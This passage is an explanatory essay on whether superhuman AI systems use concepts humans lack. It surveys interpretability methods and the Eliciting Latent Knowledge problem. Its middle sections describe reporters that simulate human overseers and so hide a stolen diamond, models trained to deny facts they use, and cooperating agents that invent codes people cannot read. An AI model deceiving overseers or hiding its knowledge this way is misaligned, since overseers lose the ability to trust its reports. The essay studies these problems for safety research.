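# Whether superhuman competence requires concepts outside human vocabulary

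## What the question asks and how a network's concepts are found

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform every human expert at a particular task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Some researchers think these systems must draw distinctions for which people have no words. Others think they combine ideas people already have, only faster and in greater numbers. The answer matters to anyone who wants to check what a system is doing, because people can't check a reason they can neither state nor learn.

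In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in a match. Its 37th move in the second game, which it also won, was very unlike the usual play of top humans. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no person had thought of and that people have yet to understand. But AlphaGo could also have used only ideas that any strong player has, and found that the move was best by looking further ahead than a person can. The game record alone cannot show which of these happened.

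Chess players run into the same gap when they prepare with chess programs, called engines. An engine picks the move most likely to win but, as TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* points out, does not explain the choice in human terms. A player who memorises its moves looks strong until the opponent plays something else. The memorised moves don't help the player find the next one, and the player can then lose without understanding why.

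### Concepts, vocabulary and competence

A concept is a distinction that a person or system draws, stores and reuses in many situations. A chess player who has the concept of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, can spot forks in positions they have never seen, unlike someone who has only memorised a game with a fork in it.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes human concepts as elements of thought that people can recombine. A person who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can reuse either in other thoughts. The encyclopedia also ties concepts to deliberate conscious thought. The definition above omits this requirement because it would rule out machine concepts before any evidence was considered. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mental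 representations, abilities and abstract objects as the main options. A distinction that a system stores and reuses could be a representation or an ability, but hardly an abstract object.

Human vocabulary means all the terms people now have in any language, including technical and mathematical ones. It includes the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and coziness in company, even though English has no equivalent. A network's concept is also part of human vocabulary even if only a few biologists could name it.

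Superhuman competence means performing a task better than the best human experts. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ a year later. Because the comparison covers the whole task, a superhuman system can still do worse than people on parts of it. The Chess.com article *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* collects examples, including an endgame move by Alexei Shirov that almost any titled player would recognise at once, partly because it is famous. A system may therefore lack some human concepts and still beat the people who have them.

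### How unfamiliar a concept can be

A concept with no human term may be only slightly strange, or very strange indeed.

An unnamed concept has no term of its own, but a short phrase in existing terms can describe it. Before someone coined "doomscroll", people already knew the habit and could have described it as "reading on and on through bad news on a phone".

A new but teachable concept has no short description in existing terms, though people can learn it from examples or instruction. Suppose a chemist makes a compound with a smell unlike any other. No phrase would convey the smell to someone who hasn't smelled it, but most people could recognize it after a few sniffs. Hewitt and colleagues classify the patterns that four chess champions learned from the program AlphaZero as concepts of this kind.

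An ungraspable concept is one that no person could learn to use, however it was taught. There is no agreed example, so this one is hypothetical. A machine sorts blood samples into two groups using ten thousand measurements, and any few hundred of them alone reveal nothing about the group. Patients in the two groups respond differently to a drug. A doctor could read a patient's group off a screen, but could never learn to recognize it from the measurements, even with practice.

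The line between an unnamed concept and a teachable one is a matter of degree, since it depends on how long a description can be and still count as short. The line also moves, because a concept joins human vocabulary once people learn and name it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. Their case for new words is largely practical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". That argument would hold even if every machine concept were merely unnamed, so the paper's title sounds stronger than its argument requires. The paper also assumes that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. It gives examples but does not try to measure the difference.

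### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that superhuman systems need non-human concepts can mean several things. The strongest version, the necessity claim, is that no system can exceed human experts without concepts that humans have no term for. A counterexample from chess refutes this version.

A chess endgame tablebase lists every legal position with a small number of pieces, together with the result if both sides play perfectly. A computer builds one backwards, marking every position that is already checkmate, then every position from which a player can force checkmate in one move, and so on until it can add no more. The remaining positions are draws. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, and they include forced wins more than five hundred moves long, far beyond what any grandmaster could find. Yet for each position, a table records only whether it is won, drawn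 or lost, and how far away the result or the next decisive step is, and people have terms for all of these.

A defender of the necessity claim can reasonably exclude lookup tables, but doing so replaces it with the tendency claim that systems with limited memory and computation, trained to exceed experts, will form concepts that lack a human term. Tablebases are not evidence against the tendency claim, because their strength comes from storage. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes in their most compact complete form. Eight-piece tables would need an estimated two petabytes, roughly a hundred times as much, and a game of chess starts with thirty-two pieces. A system that cannot store the answers has to find regularities instead, and researchers have to determine case by case whether those regularities already have names.

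The ungraspability claim goes further and holds that humans could not learn some of these concepts, however they were taught. Evidence for the tendency claim can count against it. If researchers found that a chess program had a hundred concepts with no human term, and taught all of them to grandmasters, this would strongly support the tendency claim but give reason to doubt that this program had any ungraspable concepts. It would not affect the case for the necessity claim, since another program might reach the same strength with familiar ideas alone. A failure to teach a concept would also be hard to interpret, because better lessons might have worked.

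### Activations and probes

To test the tendency claim on a neural network, researchers need a way to find the network's concepts. A network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are called its activations. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers know the network's arithmetic exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see.

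A concept can be spread across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 might mean "chair", and 2 and 3 might mean "bread". With 512 neurons, there are 130,816 such pairs. Researchers more often treat the activations as coordinates of a point in space and look for directions in that space. A direction gives each neuron's activation a fixed weight. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to some regularity in the input.

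The oldest of the common methods is the probe, a simple classifier used to detect a chosen concept in a network's activations. Researchers collect inputs, label each one by whether the concept applies, record the network's activations, and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. If it does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest total.

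A network trained on the board game Othello shows how well this can work and how easily it can go wrong. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes the original experiment, in which the network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. The researchers then looked for the board in the network's activations, labelling each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly but more complex, non-linear probes did well, so the network seemed to store the board in some complicated form.

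Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With black and white as labels, a linear probe got at most 75% of squares right, not far above the 62% from always guessing each square's most likely state. With the new labels it reached 99.6%. The labels matter because a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to reverse its output depending on whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do.

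Researchers began with the wrong labels, even though the right ones, "mine" and "yours", are ordinary words. A low probe score therefore does not show that a network lacks a concept, or even that it stores the concept in a complicated way. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists the need to define the property in advance among the method's basic limitations. This limitation is especially serious for concepts without a human term, because a probe finds only what its maker thought to label.

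High scores can also mislead. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used artificial tasks in which one property of the input was random noise, unrelated to the answer. Probes could still read that property from the network well above chance. A flexible enough probe can also score well through its own learning. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network.

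### Steering

Researchers usually intervene by steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction and observing how the output changes. They replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and the number α sets the strength of the change.

Nanda and colleagues did this to the Othello network in 1,000 test positions. They pushed the activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, as though the disc there had changed sides, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. This is much better evidence than a probe score because it shows that the network's predictions depend on the direction and that the direction works as its label implies.

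In the second half of the game, however, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also use simpler shortcuts once few squares are empty. Barez and colleagues add that steering can disturb several features at once or work through a path that the network does not normally use, so they treat successful steering as evidence of influence and not as an explanation. If researchers delete a direction and nothing changes, that result is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

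One advantage of steering for this question is that researchers can push along any direction without having a name for it. They still have to describe what changed, though, and if the effect is unfamiliar, they may not know what to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who do not want to choose the concepts beforehand can use a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few of them. There are often several times as many features as activations in the set. In one common version, researchers fix the number of features that may be active at once, typically between 32 and 150. Afterwards, they look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to say what those inputs have in common.

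In principle, a sparse autoencoder can find a concept that nobody was looking for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends the method on these grounds, while granting that other tools may be better for acting on concepts that researchers already know. "Unknown" here means unknown before the search. An autoencoder might reveal that a medical model relies on a detail nobody had suspected, but that detail might already have a name.

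It is harder to tell a concept of the network from a by-product of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that doesn't respond to "short", because a separate feature for that word responds instead. Someone who didn't know this might mistake the first feature for a strange machine concept. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature for "bank" into separate features for investment banks and river banks, so the number of features is not a count of the network's concepts. When researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. This makes unfamiliar concepts hard to identify, since a rare feature that no one can label may not appear in another training run.

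Autoencoders may not give better units than the network's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in one type of layer form as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do. Whichever units researchers choose, a person or another language model has to label them, and the easy choice is the nearest familiar word. For example, OpenAI researchers named one neuron the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather use a new word, as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

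Some newer methods translate activations directly into words. The Jacobian lens, used in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how strongly an activation pushes a language model towards each entry in its list of words and word fragments. Barez and colleagues note that this can garble even a concept that has a name. The model handles "photoperiodism" in pieces, so the concept may appear only as "photo". A concept with no word could at best appear as the existing words nearest to it.

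## The argument that better prediction may need different concepts

The tendency claim needs a reason why training would lead a system away from the concepts people already have. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give one in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make powerful AI systems safe. They were working on a different problem, how to get a system to report facts that shape its predictions but don't appear in its outputs. The obstacle they discuss at greatest length is that the system's model of the world may not match a person's.

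### The SmartVault

The running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many anti-theft devices for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

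People can judge a video even when they can't follow the actions that lead to it. But the same video of a diamond on its pedestal can result whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and put a screen showing a picture of the room in front of the camera. Both outcomes are scored equally in a search for good-looking videos.

If the predictor gets the picture right by predicting that a screen will go up, some of its activations depend on the screen. Christiano and colleagues say that it therefore "knows" about the screen, and they call this knowledge latent because the video doesn't reveal it. To extract it, they consider adding a reporter, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and have to hope that it also answers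 honestly in cases that would fool them.

### Direct translators and human simulators

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for something that can vary and arrows show which nodes directly affect which others. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Anyone who observes some of the nodes can then calculate probabilities for the rest.

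Suppose a guard thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft tonight, and that 1% of thieves would use a perfect screen. If the guard then sees the diamond on video, there was either no theft (probability 0.9) or a theft with a screen (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The chance that the diamond is gone is 0.001 / 0.901, or about 0.1%. A predictor that recognises the planned actions as steps for putting up a screen would give a far higher probability for the same video.

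The nodes serve as concepts, and the two nets may have different nodes. A person might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter could search these points for the diamond and then give the matching value from the person's node. Christiano and colleagues use the term "direct translator" for a reporter that converts the predictor's nodes into human ones.

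Training might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. If the screen would fool people, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Both reporters get the same score as long as people label every training case correctly. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

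Training that favours simplicity may not favour the direct translator if the two nets are very different. The direct translator needs a rule for each human concept, and these rules get longer as the nets diverge, whereas the human simulator needs the whole human model. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by three fixed rules. They imagine people who see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and who infer from these totals that various moving and flickering objects exist. If a predictor tracks every cell, a direct translator has to store the full cell pattern of every object. These patterns grow in proportion to the size of the objects, while the people's own rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. Beyond some size, the human simulator is simpler.

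### From better inference to ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues develop the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where the proposal would fail. Three rounds lead to the idea that the predictor may not use human concepts at all.

The builder first suggests having a person operate the vault and try to fool the others. The operator knows what really happened, so they can label the case correctly. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9 to take over the camera. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will find nothing wrong, and training will penalise a reporter that copies this observer's wrong answer. The breaker replies with "better inference in the human Bayes net", a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred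 flaws. This reporter gets every training case right but still uses only human concepts, so it would miss an attack that relied on a physical effect in transistors that no person understands.

So the builder proposes to improve human understanding, with AI assistants that speed up science and explain what they find. The breaker answers that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the network's weights in many small steps that each reduce its error, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the result. Christiano and colleagues ask readers to compare a future version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts protein shapes, with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They think the explaining system could well cost much more to train. If so, human understanding would fall behind the predictor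 on a similar budget.

This is an intuition about how much computation is needed, and they offer no measurements to support it. It also doesn't show that the network requiring less computation has unfamiliar concepts. An explanation might require more computation because it has to track forces between thousands of atoms, even if chemists can describe all those forces. Whether folding networks use concepts that biologists know is an empirical question, discussed later.

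In the last round, the builder replaces ordinary science with an optimiser that searches for the changes to the human Bayes net that would most improve its predictions. People would adopt the improved net and use it to label the training cases. Ideally, the search would add what people don't know about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the best net might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, or might keep those nodes and change what they stand for. People could then predict the video very well without knowing how to tell from the net whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a person or system uses to model the world.

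They don't regard the problem as hopeless, though they couldn't give a procedure for recognising the right match in every net. They compare it to receiving from aliens the program that runs our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules by themselves, but perhaps only a few years to find themselves in it once they could watch it run.

### Lower-level, higher-level and messy mismatches

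A mismatch can arise because the machine models the world at a lower level than people do. People might think about solid objects while the machine models atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the machine models vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues consider such cases useful for illustration but not very likely. If one did occur, they think science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with the machine, and a translation between its concepts and ours would probably be fairly easy to find.

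The machine could also work at a higher level. Their example is a system that makes long-term predictions about society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. They don't say how likely this is.

They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the machine's model is neither a finer nor a coarser version of the human one. The machine might reason directly from a tangle of correlations, or mix rules for how to think with beliefs about the world so thoroughly that nobody could separate them. Even so, they write that large language models may well think mostly in human concepts, but say they don't know enough to be confident either way.

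These cases give different evidence about whether superhuman systems have concepts that humans have no term for. A machine that models atoms where its owner thinks of diamonds has a mismatched ontology, but people have terms for everything in it. The principles about society could be unnamed concepts, or new ones that a sociologist could learn. In a messy mismatch, it's unclear whether the machine has unfamiliar concepts or hardly any concepts, because a correlation that helps in only one kind of case isn't reused widely enough to count as a concept. A machine with a messy mismatch would be very hard to check, but it would be weak evidence for the tendency claim.

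### New concepts in the history of science

Christiano and colleagues argue from hypothetical cases, but the history of science offers some evidence about what happens when people try to predict better.

Nineteenth-century physicists came to treat motion, height and heat as forms of a single quantity, energy. This let them calculate, for example, that a one-kilogram weight must fall about 427 metres to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, if all its motion turns to heat. Without the concept of energy, there is no obvious reason why a height should correspond to a temperature. Similarly, in the 1860s Gregor Mendel explained the proportions of tall and short pea plants by supposing that each plant inherits a factor, later called a gene, from each parent. If machines improve their predictions as scientists did, they too should form new concepts.

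Mendel's case also shows that people can use a concept before it has a name. Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" only in 1909, more than forty years after Mendel used the idea to explain his results. Someone who examined Mendel's reasoning in 1870 could have described the concept in a sentence or two.

Other discoveries needed no new concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) recounts how astronomers noticed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause them. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted the planet would be and found Neptune about one degree away. Astronomers already had the concepts they needed, such as planet, mass and gravity. Le Verrier later tried the same approach on an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but no planet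 was found. Einstein's general relativity explained the irregularity in 1915 by treating gravity as the curving of space and time. Nobody could have told from the irregularities alone which orbit would need new concepts.

There are other reasons not to assume the pattern holds for machines. Scientists coin concepts partly to fit an argument into a small working memory and to explain it to colleagues, and a network may have neither need. A network trained on human writing also starts with concepts such as energy and genes, so it has to form new ones only where the existing ones fall short. Finally, the history of science contains only concepts that scientists managed to learn, so we can't use it to estimate how common concepts beyond human understanding would be among machines.

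### What a stored concept saves

A second argument starts from limited memory. A system that needs the same pattern repeatedly saves space by storing it once as a unit and referring back to it.

Suppose a rule book uses an idea 500 times, and the idea takes 20 words to define. Writing out the definition every time takes 10,000 words. Defining a one-word name once and using it from then on takes about 20 + 500 = 520 words. In general, an idea with a definition of *L* words that comes up *n* times takes *nL* words without a name and about *L* + *n* with one.

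By this count, naming a 20-word idea saves words by the second use, at 22 words against 40. The formula leaves out the effort of learning a new name, remembering it and telling it apart from other names, which helps explain why people don't coin a word for every phrase they repeat. If that effort is equivalent to 1,000 words, the name is worthwhile only from the 54th use, so it would help someone who uses the idea 500 times but not someone who uses it 30 times.

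A concept is more useful the more often its pattern comes up, which is a reason to expect machines to form concepts that people lack even if both meet the same patterns. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself will encounter some arrangements of pieces thousands of times, while a grandmaster sees them twice in a career. A concept for those arrangements would help the program but wouldn't justify the effort for the grandmaster.

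The argument supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. The idea in the example can be defined in 20 existing words, so it merely lacks a name, and anyone could learn it easily. The argument gives no reason to expect concepts that have no short description. A network with billions of weights also has less need to save memory than a person does, so it might keep several rough versions of a pattern where a person would look for one neat idea. Saving memory could even lead machines and people to the same concepts, since a pattern that recurs throughout the world is worth storing for both. A later section examines this view, known as natural abstractions.

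Word counts are also hard to apply to networks, because a network uses weights and steps of computation to represent an idea, and an idea that is long in English may be short in those units. That makes it more plausible that some machine concepts have no short human description, but the arithmetic provides no estimate of how many.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for the tendency claim runs as follows.

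1. A system with limited memory and computation can't store every answer, so it has to predict from distinctions that it can reuse.
2. Training favours the distinctions that improve prediction most for what they cost, whether or not people have terms for them.
3. On tasks where systems exceed human experts, some of those distinctions have no human term.
4. Therefore, systems trained to exceed experts on these tasks will form concepts that lack a human term.

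The first premise is safe to assume for tasks as large as chess, though a messy system might reuse less than the premise suggests. The second premise describes what training rewards. It holds least clearly for language models, because they learn to predict human writing, and distinctions that people have terms for are especially useful for that.

Almost all the doubt is about the third premise. The historical argument makes it plausible, since past gains in prediction have sometimes required new concepts, and the economy argument explains how it could come about. Neither shows that it's true of any particular system, and Christiano and colleagues don't try to. In their game, the breaker wins with any situation that is consistent and physically possible, "regardless of how likely that is". They chose this rule because they fear that a safety method could work on today's systems and then fail,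 with little warning, on more capable ones. That is a good reason to prepare for ontology mismatch, but it doesn't show how often mismatch occurs.

The necessity claim would need the much stronger premise that no combination of concepts with human terms could ever match the system's performance. Nothing in the ARC report supports that premise, and the report's point about gradient descent and science counts against it. That point is that human understanding might take far more computation to reach the same knowledge, which allows that it could eventually do so. The report doesn't support the ungraspability claim either, since its authors think people might learn to read even a very foreign model within a few years.

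The human simulator also complicates the opposite argument when it relies on finding human concepts inside a machine. A system may hold a human concept only because it has to predict what people will say. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that explains flu by viruses, overseen by people who blame miasma, or bad air. The AI would use its concept of a virus to predict who will fall ill, but it would also need the concept of miasma to predict what its overseers will write about the outbreak. A probe could find miasma in its activations, and steering along that direction could change what it writes about bad air, even though the concept played no part in its medical forecasts. To show that a system reasons with a human concept, researchers have to show that its performance on the task itself depends on that concept.

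### What later work has read out of models

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it found new counterexamples to the main families of ideas. One proposal assumed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in an honest answer. A human simulator can break this pattern, because its answer flips abruptly when a screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch. ARC replied that the predictor might store its model of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would then barely alter what the predictor stores but reverse the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also seem to jump. The proposal therefore worked only if the predictor's model had a convenient form.

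This difficulty remains even when machine and human share all their concepts, so it isn't a sign of unfamiliar ones. Friedl and colleagues assume that both model the world with the same variables. They prove that developers who judge a reporter only by its behaviour, and accept any that performs well, can't be certain of getting an honest one. This holds even if the developers' feedback in training is perfect, provided they would make mistakes in some situation outside training. A reporter that predicts the developers' verdicts looks the same as an honest one until that situation arises. Friedl and colleagues leave ontology mismatch for future work, and ask what an honest answer would even be when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the machine's model.

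Experiments have had more success, at least with knowledge that people can already name. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes recovered correct answers from a language model's activations even when the model's output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. The most effective method was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the fact without any use of activations.

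These researchers knew what they were looking for, and methods that have to find the truth without correct labels do worse. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, and others trained only on easy questions, on two sizes of the language model Llama 3.1. When the task was to separate true political statements from false ones, most of the methods separated them by political leaning instead. None was reliable across all the tests. A method that can confuse truth with political leaning, when we have words for both, offers little hope of picking out the right concept among ones we have no words for.

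The most direct attempt to put a model's knowledge into human terms is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns a set of activations into a short English text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activations accurately. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured between 60% and 80% of the variance, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is a perfect copy.

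The texts carry real information. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the text for its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the text to describe a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. About half the time, the model then ended its line to match the new text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on naming a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original writing, so its activations held information that it couldn't put into an answer. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the writing alone, so the small model's gap may reflect its limited ability more than any foreign way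 of thinking.

But a text can be good enough to rebuild the activations and still misdescribe them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection, and an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports it. The experiment used the rebuilding network to judge which of two descriptions better fitted a set of activations. The right description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat copies of itself with a single claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The false claims were about the conversation the model had just read, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's own reasoning should be harder to get right. More training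 may not help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that it made descriptions better at predicting what a model would do but also added more unsupported details.

As with the Jacobian lens, an unfamiliar concept could appear in these descriptions only as a paraphrase, if at all. The 20–40% of variance that the descriptions fail to recover may include such concepts, but it also includes information that didn't fit in a short text and information that the second network failed to reconstruct, so its size doesn't measure how much of the model lies outside human vocabulary.

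## Whether a machine's concept could lie beyond human language

Every method described so far needs a person or another model to put a network's concepts into words, before or after the search. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model might use distinctions that fit no human concept. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign".

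M is the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H is the subset that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The rest of M is X, the set of xeno-representations. These definitions do not guarantee that X has any members.

The claim depends largely on what "adequately" means. Unnamed, teachable and ungraspable concepts could all seem to have no human counterpart when researchers first find them. The paper's examples, all hypothetical, cover this whole range. One, the "echoid", makes distant parts of a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say that people could describe it completely, so it would merely be unnamed. "Xeno folds", at the other extreme, are structures spread over many layers, and any single measurement shows only part of them. Only something like a xeno fold could support the claim that a concept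 is ungraspable.

### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues think researchers could study a network's concepts without being able to say what they mean, just as an astronomer can record the position and brightness of a point of light before anyone knows what it is. Researchers could find a direction in the activations, list the inputs that activate it and measure what happens when they steer along it.

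One of their examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that alters a computer program's result. "Overturned expectation" roughly fits all four. But the feature might respond to only some overturned expectations, in a consistent pattern that label doesn't describe.

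They propose three signs of a xeno-representation. Researchers can find it again across many inputs, changing it has reproducible effects, and descriptions of it stay poor or unstable even though the structure is stable. The first two are good tests of any feature. The third is weaker, because a bad description may only mean that nobody has thought of a good one. A more direct test would be to show people cases where the feature is active and cases where it isn't, and see whether they learn to sort new ones. Researchers have tried something similar with chess grandmasters, as a later section describes.

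Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, such as refusal, sentiment and truth. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with room for many. They argue that this happens because researchers mostly look for concepts they can already name, and tend to judge anything else they find by whether they can label it.

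Because of this bias, a long list of familiar features is poor evidence that unfamiliar ones are absent, though it isn't evidence that they are present either. For language models, training on human writing is also a simpler explanation for the familiar features, and the paper accepts it as a partial one.

The paper also suggests how training could lead models away from human concepts. When developers train several AI agents to cooperate, the training rewards messages that help the other agents, whether or not a person could read them. In earlier experiments, agents trained this way invented codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Such codes can still stand for familiar things, though. In one of those experiments, by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, the agents exchanged information about the colour, shape and style of simple objects.

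### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a network contains more possible distinctions than there are descriptions. They define a property as any way of dividing a network's possible states into those that have it and those that don't. Two on/off units have four states (both off, both on, only the first on, or only the second on). A property can include or exclude each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties.

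If a machine's activations can be any real number, it has infinitely many possible states, and some properties of those states have no finite description. All finite texts can be put in one endless list, with the shortest first and texts of equal length in alphabetical order, so the properties they describe can be listed too. But no list can contain every property. To build a property missing from a given list, pick a different state for each listed property, and let the new property hold for that state exactly when the listed one does not. The new property then differs from every listed one in at least one state. Applied to the list of properties that texts describe, this method gives a property that no finite text describes.

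Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so their networks have finitely many states, and Pierucci and colleagues concede that the gap then becomes one of length. It still looks enormous. Twenty on/off units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and so 2^1,048,576 properties. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000^1,000, or about 2^15,610, different texts of 1,000 words. Even if each text described a different property, they would cover almost none of the properties. Covering them all would require texts of about 67,000 words, the length of a novel.

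But nearly all of these properties are arbitrary lists of states, which the network can't pick out either. Suppose a network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each reads the twenty units and answers yes or no. Its weights take up 160,000 bits, and a word chosen from 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so a text of roughly 10,000 words could record them all. With this text and a short account of how the parts connect, anyone could calculate the network's answer for every state, so together they describe the property it picks out. There are at most 2^160,000 ways to set the weights, so a network of this design could draw only a tiny fraction of the 2^1,048,576 distinctions.

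A defender could correctly point out that a list of weights can locate a concept without making its meaning clear. But the counting argument is about which properties have any finite description, and the paper explicitly allows descriptions in mathematics and computer code. By that standard, every distinction that a real network draws has a description.

The description may still be useless to a person. Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, has about four billion weights. Writing them out in the same way would take about four billion words, and reading those at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 30 years. A single concept might need far fewer words, but nobody would learn it by reading numbers. The difficulty is therefore whether a description is short and clear enough for people to use, which counting properties can't settle.

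### Whether an untranslatable language makes sense

Philosophers argued about foreign concepts long before anyone looked for them in networks. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) doubts that the idea of a radically different system of concepts makes sense. He assumes that such a system comes with a language, so two groups have different systems only if nobody can translate between their languages.

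Davidson first considers a language that we can't translate at all. For it to express a rival view of the world rather than be mere noise, most of what its speakers accept would have to be true. But he argues that we don't understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. For example, an English speaker would explain that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, which relies on a translation. So we don't know how to test whether a language is "largely true but not translatable".

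An interpreter's word wouldn't establish that a language can't be translated into ours. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian tells us that they can translate Plutonian. Davidson argues that we would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

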